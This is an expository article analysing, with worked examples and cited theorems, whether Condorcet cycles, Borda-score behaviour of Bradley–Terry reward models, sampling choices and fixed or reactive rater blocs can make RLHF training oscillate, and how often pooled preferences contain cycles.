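# Can Condorcet cycles, Borda aggregation or a contrarian group of raters make training on human feedback oscillate?

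## Pooled feedback, Borda scores and Condorcet cycles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects many people's judgements of a language model's answers and trains the model to give the kind of answers they preferred. People disagree about what makes a good answer, so the training also determines how much each person's preferences count, usually without anyone deciding it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has dealt with this problem since the eighteenth century. One of its oldest findings is that majority preferences can form a cycle. A group may prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, even though each member's own preferences are consistent. No option in such a cycle beats all the others, so one might suspect that a model trained on these preferences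 would never settle.

### From one comparison to a trained model

The basic unit of feedback is a comparison, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers merge the comparisons from all raters into one dataset, the pool. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this merging is anonymous, so the model that learns from the data never receives the raters' identities, even though they affect the data.

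For a single prompt, the entry P_ij of the preference matrix P is the share of the pool that prefers answer i to answer j. If answer 1 won 60 of its 100 comparisons with answer 2, then P_12 = 0.6 and P_21 = 0.4. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie, so P_ii = ½. Raters may see some pairs more often than others, and the sampling distribution μ is how often each answer appears. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the two answers in each pair are independent draws from μ, so the probability that answers i and j are compared is proportional to μ_i × μ_j. The distribution μ may be uniform over all candidates, or it may be the output distribution of a deployed model.

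The next step replaces the table with scores. A reward model gives each answer a single number r, and developers usually fit it under the Bradley–Terry assumption, which ties the chance of preferring i to j to the difference between their scores:

P_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Equal scores mean an even split, a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the fitting rule, which is to choose the scores that minimise the sum of log(1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser)) over all comparisons. The penalty for a comparison is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's and grows when the order is wrong. Scores always rank the answers or tie them, so they cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

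Finally the developer trains the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The update strength β sets how much movement a given gain in reward can buy. At the exact optimum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the reward model puts one of them half a point ahead. With β = 1 the favoured answer ends up with 62% of the probability the two share, and with β = 10 it gets 99%. Halpern and colleagues warn for this reason that a strong update can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

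### The Borda score

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed using points to combine rankings. With m candidates, each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last. The candidate with the most points wins.

The Borda score can also be defined using only pairwise comparisons, without rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, who can stand here for 21 raters and four answers. Three raters rank the answers A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. Answer B is the first choice of 7 raters, the second of 9 and the third of 5, so it earns 3 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 44 points. B also gets 44 votes in total from its head-to-head contests, with 13 against A, 10 against C and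 21 against D.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Votes against D | Borda points | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 38% |
| B | 13 | – | 10 | 21 | 44 | 70% |
| C | 13 | 11 | – | 14 | 38 | 60% |
| D | 13 | 0 | 7 | – | 20 | 32% |

The two methods have to agree. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that the points a voter gives a candidate equal the number of candidates that voter ranks below it, and that each point is therefore one pairwise contest won. Dividing a candidate's total points by its number of contests (here 3 opponents × 21 raters = 63) gives its average win rate.

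For training data, the useful version of the Borda score is answer i's win rate against an opponent drawn from the sampling distribution μ. This win rate is the sum of μ_j × P_ij over all j, so it depends on how often each answer is sampled. In the table, B leads C only because D is included, and everyone ranks D below B. If D is sampled less than one fourteenth as often as B and C together, C has the higher score. This matters for RLHF because a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved.

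A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer by majority. Here that answer is C, regardless of the sampling, because it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. The Borda score depends on the size of each victory, while Condorcet's criterion depends only on which answer won. The two can therefore disagree even when the majorities form a consistent order, which here is C, B, D, A.

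### How consistent raters produce a cycle

Some pools have no Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard example, which three raters are enough to build:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Raters X and Z prefer answer 1 to answer 2, X and Y prefer 2 to 3, and Y and Z prefer 3 to 1. Each answer therefore beats the next by two votes to one, and the majorities form a Condorcet cycle even though each rater's own preferences are consistent.

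The camps need not be equal in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the paradox with three types of annotator. The condition for a cycle is that each type makes up less than half the population. If 45% of raters think like X, 35% like Y and 20% like Z, answer 1 beats 2 with 65% of the votes, 2 beats 3 with 80%, and 3 beats 1 with 55%.

For calculations a symmetric version is more convenient, in which every answer beats the next by the same share, ½ + a. The number a is the cycle margin. Chen and colleagues use this matrix, with a anywhere between 0 and ½:

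| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | ½ | ½ + a | ½ − a |
| Answer 2 | ½ − a | ½ | ½ + a |
| Answer 3 | ½ + a | ½ − a | ½ |

The three raters above give a = ⅔ − ½ = ⅙, and consistent raters who each judge all three pairs cannot produce a larger margin. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "1 over 2", "2 over 3" and "3 over 1". The three winning shares therefore add to at most 2, so their average is at most ⅔. A margin above ⅙ means some raters contradicted themselves or different people judged different pairs.

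Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. It requires that if 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3, then 1 beats 3 by at least the larger of those two shares. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy it, because their odds multiply along a chain: shares of 60% and 70% imply 78% for the outer pair. *To stay discovered* (2018), a mathematical paper on tournaments, includes a proof that the condition holds exactly when the higher-ranked of any two answers does at least as well against every opponent. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses this second form as its definition. When the condition holds, no choice of opponents can put the lower-ranked answer ahead on average win rate. The 21 raters violate it although their majorities contain no cycle. Answer C beats B, and B beats D unanimously, yet C beats D with only 14 votes of 21.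 A pool without cycles may therefore still have a Borda ranking that depends on the sampling.

### Inconsistent people and inconsistent pools

Real raters are less consistent than X, Y and Z. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbot answers, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of them (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where the participant had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but such instability can have a large effect on pooled ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators from rating data reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

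A person whose answers vary from day to day does not necessarily have circular preferences. In a 2015 commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter reanalysed data from *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Kalenscher et al., 2010), in which 30 people each chose between ten pairs of lotteries, 20 times per pair. A simple index had classed 18 of the 30 as intransitive. Brown and colleagues instead compared statistical models, including some in which a person has one consistent ranking but makes errors, or switches between several consistent rankings. Only 7 people were best fitted by a model that permits circular preferences. A transitive model fitted 14, and the results for the other 9 were inconclusive.

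In one of those models, a single rater who holds X's ranking on a third of days, Y's on another third and Z's on the rest produces the same two-thirds majorities as three people who each hold one of the rankings. Once a developer has merged the comparisons and removed the names, they can't tell from the data which of the two caused a cycle. To do that, they need rater identities and repeated questions.

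### Four meanings of "oscillate"

People who worry that cyclic feedback makes training oscillate may have any of four things in mind.

The first is the cycle in the majority relation itself. It is a pattern in the matrix for X, Y and Z, and it doesn't change over time, just as the rules of rock-paper-scissors don't change while people play.

A learned ranking can also change between retrainings, but this differs from oscillation because the ranking need never change back. A developer might fit one reward model in spring and another in autumn, and find a different answer ranked first. New raters, chance variation in a close contest, or a change in which answers the raters compared could cause this. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that the fitted reward depends on the sampling distribution. With the 21 raters, removing most of the comparisons that involve D changes the top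 answer from B to C, though no rater has changed their mind.

A policy can circle from round to round only if training has a feedback loop. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes training that alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. In such a loop, the current policy generates at least some of the answers that raters compare for the next round. If it mostly gives answer 1, raters will mostly compare other answers with answer 1, and in a cycle answer 3 does well in those comparisons. If the policy then moves to answer 3, answer 2 will look best, and after that answer 1 again. Whether the policy keeps circling or settles on a mixture of the three depends on the settings. Chen and colleagues describe their version of the loop with the update strength β and two other settings. The on-policy share λ is the fraction of compared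 answers that come from the current policy rather than a fixed source. The reference refresh α runs from 0, where the reference policy never changes, to 1, where it is always the latest policy.

The fourth meaning concerns the raters. In *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks*, Boudourides (2026) studies people who revise their rankings towards those of their neighbours, and finds that they can end up alternating between rankings for ever. The study does not involve training a model.

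### Two kinds of contrarian

The word "contrarian" is also ambiguous unless we specify what the raters disagree with. Researchers who model how opinions spread distinguish two kinds of agent. *Balancer effects in opinion dynamics* (2015) describes inflexible agents, who keep one opinion whatever others think, and contrarians, who act against the local majority. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) dates the inflexible agent to 1997 and the contrarian to 2004.

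The counterparts in RLHF are a fixed bloc, whose members report the same ranking in every round whatever the model does, and a reactive bloc, whose members always vote against whatever the current model favours. Usage of "contrarian" varies, and the "contrarian camps" in Boudourides's model are fixed blocs because their rankings never change. For either kind, the bloc share q is the fraction of the pool's comparisons that the bloc supplies.

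Suppose that 60% of ordinary raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and that a bloc supplies a fifth of the comparisons. If the bloc is fixed and always votes for answer 2, answer 1's share of the pool falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48% and stays there. A reactive bloc votes against whichever answer the model favours, so the share is also 48% while the model favours answer 1. If the model comes to favour answer 2, the bloc switches sides and answer 1's share rises to 68%. A fixed bloc therefore changes the preference matrix once, while a reactive bloc makes the matrix depend on the policy.

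The question about oscillation therefore has three parts. If the pool is fixed, does a Condorcet cycle in it make the learned ranking change from one retraining to the next? If the policy writes the answers that raters compare, for which values of a, α, β and λ does a cycle make the policy circle? If the pool would otherwise lead to a stable result, can a fixed or reactive bloc force an oscillation, and how large must its share q be?

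## What a reward model does with a Condorcet cycle

A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to a fixed pool of comparisons gets one ranking, even if the comparisons contain a Condorcet cycle. Refitting the same comparisons gives the same ranking, so nothing oscillates. The cycle does limit how well any set of scores can match the raters' choices, and it makes the ranking depend on which answers the raters compared.

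### One pool, one ranking

Take a single prompt and suppose that the developer can give each answer i any score r_i. Write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the model predicts a share of σ(r_i − r_j) for answer i against answer j. When the two answers in a comparison are independent draws from μ, the penalty that the developer minimises is, up to a constant factor,

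L(r) = −Σ_i Σ_j μ_i μ_j P_ij log σ(r_i − r_j)

Every term in this sum is convex, meaning it curves upwards like the inside of a bowl, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. The loss L therefore has no separate local minima where two fits could stop. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that L has exactly one minimum once the developer adds a small penalty on large scores, λ/2 times the sum of their squares. Without the penalty, adding the same constant to every score leaves L unchanged, because only differences between scores enter the formula. L may also have no minimum. For instance, if an answer wins all its comparisons, raising its score always lowers L further.

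This rules out oscillation on a fixed pool. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the scores in small steps that each lower L, so the scores can't return to values they have left. If the steps are too large, the scores can overshoot the minimum and jump back and forth around it, but that can happen with any data, cyclic or not.

Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell describes the order of the scores at the minimum: r_i > r_k exactly when answer i has a higher Borda score than answer k. The proof is short. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score is zero, and for answer i this condition simplifies to

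Σ_j μ_j P_ij = Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j)

The left side is the answer's Borda score, its actual win rate against opponents drawn from μ. The right side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for it. The best fit therefore reproduces every answer's average win rate, even if it gets every pair wrong. Let h(x) = Σ_j μ_j σ(x − r_j) be the predicted win rate of an answer with score x. The function h is the same for all answers and increases with x. Since each answer's Borda score equals h(r_i), ranking the answers by r gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

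Siththaranjan and colleagues start from the same condition but argue by contradiction, and only for uniform sampling. Chen and colleagues derive the equation with μ for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons with the same logistic loss and no separate reward model.

The theorem assumes that raters see all pairs equally often, that data is unlimited, so the observed shares equal P, and that the developer can set each answer's score freely. The derivation above relaxes the first assumption to independent draws from any μ, provided that the penalty on large scores is negligible, because under uneven sampling the penalty pulls rarely sampled answers more strongly towards zero. If the dataset leaves out some pairs altogether, answers no longer face the same opponents and the argument with h fails. A real reward model is a neural network that computes scores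 from features of the text, so it can't always set each score freely, and two training runs may produce somewhat different scores.

A small experiment suggests that the result can hold even when these conditions are not fully met. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the numbers between 0 and 1 as the alternatives. An alternative a below 0.8 was always worth a, while one above 0.8 was worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a coin flip hidden from the model. The expected value is a in both cases, so a model that learned expected values would give steadily rising scores. The Borda score falls at 0.8, from a win rate of about 90% to about 45%, because the risky alternatives lose almost every comparison when they are worth nothing. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score.

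### Majorities that no scores can represent

A reward model that doesn't predict the right probabilities might still give the higher score to whichever of two answers a majority prefers. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no exact ties, scores that do this for every pair of answers exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

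Scores can't run in a circle, so a cycle rules them out. If there is no cycle and no tie, the majorities put the answers in a single order, and the developer can simply number them from the bottom up. The condition is also easy to check, because Liu and colleagues show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. Answers 1 and 3 must also stand in some relation. If 3 beats 1, then 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, and if 1 beats 3, then 1, 3 and 4 do. A developer who wants to know whether a set of answers contains any cycle therefore needs to look only at triples. (How often real pools contain one is a separate, empirical question.)

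The theorem concerns whether any scores match every majority preference, but a Bradley–Terry fit may not find such scores even when they exist. The 21 raters described earlier have the majority order C, B, D, A, which the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 would represent. The fit still ranks B first, because B has a higher Borda score than C. So a reward model must contradict at least one majority preference when there is a cycle, and may do so even without one.

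### Scores plus a circular remainder

A decomposition of the preference matrix shows what the fit keeps and what it discards. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters’ paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, borrowed it from electrical engineering, where the same linear algebra splits the current in a circuit into two components. Zwicker worked with vote counts, but shares serve equally well. For three answers, each majority margin is the sum of two parts:

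P_ij − ½ = (s_i − s_j) + c

for the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1. Here s_i is answer i's average margin over all three answers, counting the tie with itself, which is its Borda score under uniform sampling minus one half. The remainder c is the same for all three pairs and equals the average of the three margins round the circle. HodgeRank, a later ranking method, uses a more general version of the split for larger sets of answers.

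Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2 in 80% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 60%, and 3 beats 1 in 60%. The margins are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The average margin is (0 + 0.3 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.067 for answer 1, (−0.3 + 0 + 0.1) / 3 = −0.067 for answer 2, and (0.1 − 0.1 + 0) / 3 = 0 for answer 3. The remainder is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.167.

| Pair | Share in the pool | Margin over ½ | Score difference | Circular remainder | Share predicted by the Bradley–Terry fit |
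|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.80 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.63 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.60 | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0.167 | 0.43 |
| 3 against 1 | 0.60 | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0.167 | 0.43 |

The last column comes from solving the condition for the minimum under uniform sampling, which gives fitted scores of about 0.27 for answer 1, 0 for answer 3 and −0.27 for answer 2. These scores differ from the s values because they are on the logistic scale, but the order is the same. Although the pool contains a perfect cycle, the reward model scores answer 1 clearly highest. Its ranking, 1, 3, 2, contradicts two of the three majorities, since 60% prefer 2 to 3 and 60% prefer 3 to 1. The ranking 1, 2, 3 would have contradicted only one, so ranking by Borda score doesn't always minimise the number of contradicted majorities.

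The predicted shares miss the true ones by the same amount in each row, about 0.17, because the fit only has to match each answer's average win rate. The remainder cancels out of that average, since it adds as much to the answer's win rate against one opponent as it takes away against the other. A pool in which the true shares were 0.63, 0.43 and 0.43 would have no cycle and would produce the same scores. A developer therefore can't tell a cyclic pool from a consistent one by looking at the fitted scores, only by looking at the errors on individual pairs.

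Zwicker also used the split to explain why majority cycles occur. A cycle appears when the remainder is larger than the biggest score difference opposing it. In the example, the remainder is 0.167 and the biggest opposing difference is 0.067, so all three margins stay positive. If the remainder were 0.05, it would still be there, but the score differences would outweigh it and the majorities would form a consistent order.

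Even a rater with a consistent ranking contributes a circular part. Rater X, who ranks the answers 1, 2, 3, has margins of ½, ½ and −½ round the circle. These split into scores of ⅓, 0 and −⅓ and a remainder of ⅙. In one person's ranking, the score differences are always large enough to hide the remainder. When X, Y and Z vote together, their scores cancel, but their remainders persist because they all run in the same direction. The three reverse rankings each contribute −⅙. For a pool of complete rankings, the remainder is therefore one sixth of the difference between the share of raters whose rankings run one way round the circle and the share whose rankings run the other way. This also gives the limit of ⅙ on the cycle margin a. The example above reaches that limit because 40% of its raters think like X, 20% like Y and 40% like Z, so all the rankings run the same way round.

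### A pure cycle looks like indifference

In the symmetric cycle, where each answer beats the next with probability ½ + a, differences in reward can't represent any of the preferences. Each answer wins one contest and loses the other by the same margin, so under uniform sampling all three have a Borda score of exactly ½, and the fitted reward model gives them equal rewards. The factor e^(βr) is then the same for every answer, so the policy stays at its reference however strong the update is.

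The fit is poor, however. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures the mismatch in log-odds, the scale of Bradley–Terry scores. If each of three answers beats the next by two to one, each pair has log-odds of log 2, and the sum around the cycle is 3 log 2, or about 2.1. For any reward model, the score differences around a cycle sum to zero. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss that grows with the square of this mismatch. In the two-to-one cycle, a model that predicted the true shares would have an average loss of 0.637 per comparison between different answers. The best reward model has a loss of 0.693, the same as giving each answer a 50% chance.

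Dong and colleagues also drop the assumption that every answer can have its own score. In their example, the reward model's only input is one binary feature, which is the same for answers 1 and 3. The model has to score them equally, so the comparison between them provides no information and the cycle disappears from its data. Adding a second feature separates the two answers but brings back a cycle that scores can't fit. Richer features therefore reduce one kind of error but can increase another. In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This matters little for oscillation, because the fit is static either way, but it means that a larger reward model won't remove a cycle.

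With finite data, the exact tie between the answers' rewards breaks. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that randomness in training would probably give one answer a slightly higher reward, and the policy would then favour it even though it is no better than the others. Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons for each pair in a two-to-one cycle. Sampling error alone then produces a typical gap of about 0.15 points between two answers' scores. If the policy initially gives both answers equal probability, an update with β = 1 turns that gap into a split of 54% to 46%, and an update with β = 10 turns it into a split of 82% to 18%.

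If the developer then discards the comparisons and collects 300 new ones from the same population, each answer is again equally likely to come first, so the favourite would change in two retrainings out of three on average. This could look like oscillation, but the changes happen in random order and get smaller with more data. With 10,000 comparisons per pair, the typical gap falls to 0.015 points, and even β = 10 gives a split of only 54% to 46%.

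### Passing over the majority's favourite

A Borda ranking can put another answer above the Condorcet winner, as with the 21 raters. This can happen even when most people rank the Condorcet winner first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's first choice, so it beats both red and green by three votes to two. But red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair puts red first.

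This happens because everyone prefers red to green, while only three of the five prefer blue to green. Without green, blue wins 60% of its comparisons with red and comes first. Given these win rates, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, even though nobody has changed their mind about red or blue.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar case in which the passed-over answer also has the highest average utility. Answer a wins 60% of comparisons against b and 60% against c, while b wins 90% against c. The Borda scores are 0.57 for a and 0.60 for b, so Borda ranks b first, even though the raters' average utility is 6 for a and only 2.8 for b.

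*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conditions under which RLHF would serve majorities badly, as in these examples, rarely hold in practice. Developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, because a second would double the cost of annotation. They may still collect many comparisons per prompt. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of having a labeller rank 4 to 9 answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. If exactly one person labels each pair, every entry of P between different answers is 0 or 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that reward learning then ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and reproduces the full majority order whenever the majorities form one.

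The proof relies on the fact that when every share is 0 or 1, an answer's Borda score is its number of wins. A Condorcet winner among n answers has n − 1 wins, and no other answer can have as many. In a consistent order the win counts run n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0, so counting wins recovers the order. Ranking by the number of majority wins is called the Copeland rule, and with one label per pair it gives the same ranking as Borda.

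The result is correct, but its "majority" is one person's recorded choice, which may differ from the population's majority. In the colour example, suppose a developer picks one of the five members at random to label each pair, independently of the other pairs. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of them with probability 0.6. Blue is therefore the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels 36% of the time and red 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Red is the most likely winner in the data, even though the population prefers blue to red by three to two. If one randomly chosen person ranks all three colours, blue comes first 60% of the time, but the labels then reflect only that person's preferences.

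With one random labeller per pair, an answer's expected number of wins is still the sum of its true win shares, which is its Borda score. A neural reward model also learns from many prompts at once and gives similar answers similar scores. A thousand single labels on a thousand similar pairs may therefore act much like a thousand labels on one pair, and averaging them would again produce the Borda ranking. The experiment with numbers between 0 and 1 is some evidence for this. Its alternatives lie on a continuous scale, so exact repeats of a pair should be rare, but the learned scores still followed the Borda score of the whole population.

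Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. They also show that two other standard conditions fail when there is one label per pair. One is that an answer should rank above another if every comparison between the two favours it. This fails when the labels on three answers form a cycle, because each pair has a unanimous label but all three scores are equal. Xiao and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that reward learning can contradict majorities when some pairs have more comparisons than others, or when the score must be a linear function of features.

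When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their labels with a single majority verdict before fitting. This makes the reward model follow the Copeland rule on the actual majorities. Among the five people, it would rank blue first, red second and green third. However, it does not resolve cycles. In the pool with shares of 80%, 60% and 60%, every answer has one majority win, so the three scores become equal and no longer reflect that answer 1 won by a larger margin.

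### The same people, different comparisons, another ranking

So far the sampling has mostly been uniform. In a cycle, other choices of μ change the ranking completely. Take the symmetric cycle with a = 0.2, so that each answer beats the next with 70%, and let answer 1 make up 60% of the sampled answers and the other two 20% each. The win rates are

answer 1: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.50

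answer 2: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.42

answer 3: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58

Answer 3 comes first because it beats answer 1, the opponent it meets most often. In general, an answer's win rate equals ½ plus the margin a times the difference between the share of the answer it beats and the share of the answer that beats it. If answer 2 is the common one, answer 1 leads, and if answer 3 is, answer 2 leads. A margin of 0.2 is slightly more than consistent raters can produce when each judges every pair. At their maximum, a = ⅙, the win rates are 0.50, 0.43 and 0.57, and the order is unchanged.

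Each of these rankings would change only if μ changed, as it does when the policy itself supplies the answers.

Chen and colleagues show that some dependence on sampling is nearly unavoidable. In Proposition 28, they prove that DPO with a uniform reference policy has the same solution for every μ that gives each answer some probability if and only if P fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If P fits, the true scores make every pair's error zero, so the weight on each pair doesn't matter. For the converse, suppose μ puts almost all its weight on two answers, i and j. The solution must then reproduce P_ij almost perfectly. If the solution is the same for every μ, it must therefore reproduce every pair's probability exactly, so P must fit the Bradley–Terry model. The same reasoning applies to reward models, which minimise the same loss.

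Collecting more data doesn't help, since the result already assumes unlimited comparisons. But the result is about the exact solution, and the order of the answers can be more robust than their scores. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the order is the same for every μ, even where the gaps between scores change.

Missing pairs affect the ranking even more than uneven sampling does. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* describes a population with cyclic preferences whose dataset compares only A with B and B with C. Majorities prefer A to B and B to C, so the reward model ranks A first. Leaving out a different pair can put B or C first.

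In the earlier population with camps of 45%, 35% and 20%, 65% of people prefer answer 1 to 2, 80% prefer 2 to 3, and 55% prefer 3 to 1. A reward model trained only on the first two pairs fits both perfectly, with score gaps of 0.62 and 1.39. These add up to a gap of 2.01 between answers 1 and 3, so the model predicts that 88% of people prefer 1 to 3, when in fact 55% prefer 3. If the dataset leaves out the pair 1–2 instead, answer 2 ranks first, and if it leaves out 2–3, answer 3 does. All three datasets describe the same people, and the model fits the recorded pairs perfectly each time, so the developer couldn't detect the cycle from the training loss.

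Preferences without a cycle can have this weakness too. Chen and colleagues study identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains the policy directly on the weighted win rates. With a uniform reference policy, it therefore ranks answers in the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit. For any number of answers above two, they construct a matrix with a consistent majority order in which the choice of μ can put the best answer in any position except the last. They also prove that no single μ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first in every matrix that has one.

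For any given matrix with a Condorcet winner, however, the winner ranks first under some μ, such as one where it makes up nearly all of the sampled answers. Its win rate is then close to ½, because it is mostly compared with itself, and every other answer's win rate is below ½, because that answer is mostly compared with the winner and loses to it. The Condorcet winner therefore stays first. In a three-answer cycle, whichever answer makes up nearly all of the samples, the answer that beats it ranks first.

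## How often pooled preferences contain cycles

How much cycles affect the learned ranking in practice depends on how common they are. In probability models, cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many options, but real elections almost never contain one. No developer appears to have published how often cycles occur in the pooled feedback used to train a deployed model, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

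### Random rankings

The classical calculation assumes that each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the chance approaches 8.8%.

If the three majorities were independent coin flips, 2 of the 8 possible outcomes would be cycles, or 25%. The chance is lower because a consistent voter can't vote for all three majorities of a cycle, so voting for one makes a vote for another less likely. The covariances that Liu and colleagues calculate amount to a correlation of −⅓ between any two of these votes. With many voters the three totals follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation, and the chance that all three majorities run the same way round the circle is

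2 × (1/8 − (3/4π) × arcsin ⅓) ≈ 0.088

More options make a cycle more likely. Ten options contain 120 different triples, and with many voters about 10.5 of them are cyclic on average. Liu and colleagues bound the chance of at least one cycle by dividing the options into triples that don't overlap, so that their outcomes are independent. With three voters, each triple avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 44% for 30 options, 85% for 100 and 99.7% for 300. The true chances are higher because this calculation ignores overlapping triples.

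### The Luce-model theorem

Real answers differ in quality, so some rankings are more likely than others. In the same paper, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model. Each answer i has a positive weight λ_i. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If there are at least three raters and all weights lie between two fixed positive numbers A and B, then for n answers

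chance of a Condorcet cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches one exponentially fast as answers are added.

The constants depend on A, B and the number of raters m. For three raters, or for five or more, the proof gives the bound 1 − exp(−(A²/6B²)^m × (n − 2)/3). If the heaviest answer has twice the weight of the lightest, three raters need about 29,000 answers before this bound guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle, and five raters need about 17 million. The bound is loose, so cycles probably appear with far fewer answers, but the model does make them less likely when there are many raters. The expected share of raters who prefer i to j is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores log λ_i, so the population as a whole has no cycle. Cycles appear only because a small group of raters is a random sample, and for any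 fixed set of answers with different weights, they vanish with enough raters.

Impartial culture is the special case of equal weights, where every pair is exactly tied in the population. The 8.8% chance of a cycle then persists as the number of voters grows, but the majorities become tiny. With 10,000 voters, a typical winning share is about half a percentage point above 50%.

The theorem also leaves out the kind of disagreement that produces lasting cycles, because all raters in the Luce model draw from one distribution and so don't form opposing camps like X, Y and Z. Liu and colleagues separately ran a simulation that allows camps, randomly choosing the share of the population that holds each of the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic preferences.

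A pool of answers can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, for example when three weak answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. Liu and colleagues prove that, with n answers and m raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks only polynomially as n grows, roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of raters, rounded up. For three raters this is 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in the number of answers makes a winner about ten times less likely. The chance of having no cycle at all falls exponentially. In a large set of answers, a cycle can therefore be nearly certain while a Condorcet winner still has a fair chance of existing.

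### Do feedback pools meet the assumptions?

Cycles also occur in real data when there are few voters and many options. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy and running time as voters that rank language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It checks every set of three models against every set of three of its six measures, and finds at least one cycle in 51 subjects. Because the search covers so many combinations, finding at least one cycle in a subject is only weak evidence that cycles are common.

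Raters usually compare far fewer answers. An OpenAI labeller may rank nine answers at once, which contain only three non-overlapping triples. If three raters ranked nine answers at random, the argument from such triples would establish only that a cycle has at least a 16% chance of occurring. The theorem concerns answers that every rater has ranked, not the enormous number that a language model could write to a prompt.

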